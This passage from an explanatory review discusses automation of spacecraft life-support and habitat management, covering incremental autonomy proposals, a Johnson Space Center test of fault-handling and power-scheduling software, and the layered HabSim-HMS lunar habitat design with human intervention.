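Freed and colleagues also suggest giving software more freedom in small steps, so that managers don't have to trust it with a lot at once. Controllers might first let it adjust the timing of commands, then their order, then the method for reaching a goal, and later the choice of goals. They add in a footnote that the early steps may not save any money or work, so a project could have to pay for automation well before it benefits.

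On a trip to Mars, ground controllers would be too far away to respond quickly enough to many faults, so the crew or onboard software would have to handle them. Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, in *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System for Autonomous Spacecraft Habitat* (2018), point out that a small crew could not do all the work that ground controllers do now. A habitat may also be empty for long periods, with no crew to respond to faults.

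The case for restraint also applies to distant missions, because unreliable equipment is even more dangerous when spare parts are months away. Jones accepts that future systems with tighter recycling and smaller storage tanks would need more capable control, but he expects them to use technology developed in other industries, without special research on life-support automation.

### Who controls life support now

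In 2025 Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *HabSim-HMS* that the space station's health management, which includes monitoring equipment and dealing with faults, relies heavily on ground control. Jones reports that the individual life-support machines have their own conventional controllers, but no advanced control or automation above them. Software therefore runs each machine from moment to moment, while people on the ground look after the system's overall condition.

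Work on more ambitious automation has continued in test facilities. Aaseng and colleagues tested software for an empty habitat over several days at Johnson Space Center, with the air equipment simulated. Every five minutes, one program forecast the available power for the next two hours, and another scheduled what to turn on and listed which equipment to cut off first in a fault. If a battery or switch failed, the software shut down less important equipment and made a new schedule.

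The test covered eight scenarios and thirteen pieces of real or simulated equipment, and all the programs worked as intended. The scheduling software did much the same job as 3T's planner. But the team chose the faults, and the test lasted only days, so it could not have revealed problems that take weeks to appear.

Krishnan's team built a simulated lunar habitat that allows more human intervention. Its software diagnoses faults and schedules repairs, which use up limited supplies. The crew can view the predicted results of different decisions and adjust the low-level controllers. Ground controllers have a similar interface, but their data arrives late and over a limited connection, as it would on a real mission.

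Like the water plant, this arrangement has local controllers that hold setpoints, software above them that diagnoses and schedules, and people who can step in at different levels. Krishnan and colleagues relate their layered design to health-management systems used elsewhere in aerospace and do not say it descends from 3T. TRACLabs' procedures descend most clearly from the 1990s software, and a person still marks each action in them as manual or automated.

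Krishnan and colleagues also warn that adding automation to a complex habitat late in its design increases the risk of accidents. Freed and colleagues had found in their own projects that adapting manually controlled hardware for automation was slow and expensive. They recommended designing the equipment and its software together, with enough sensors to show what people and software had done.
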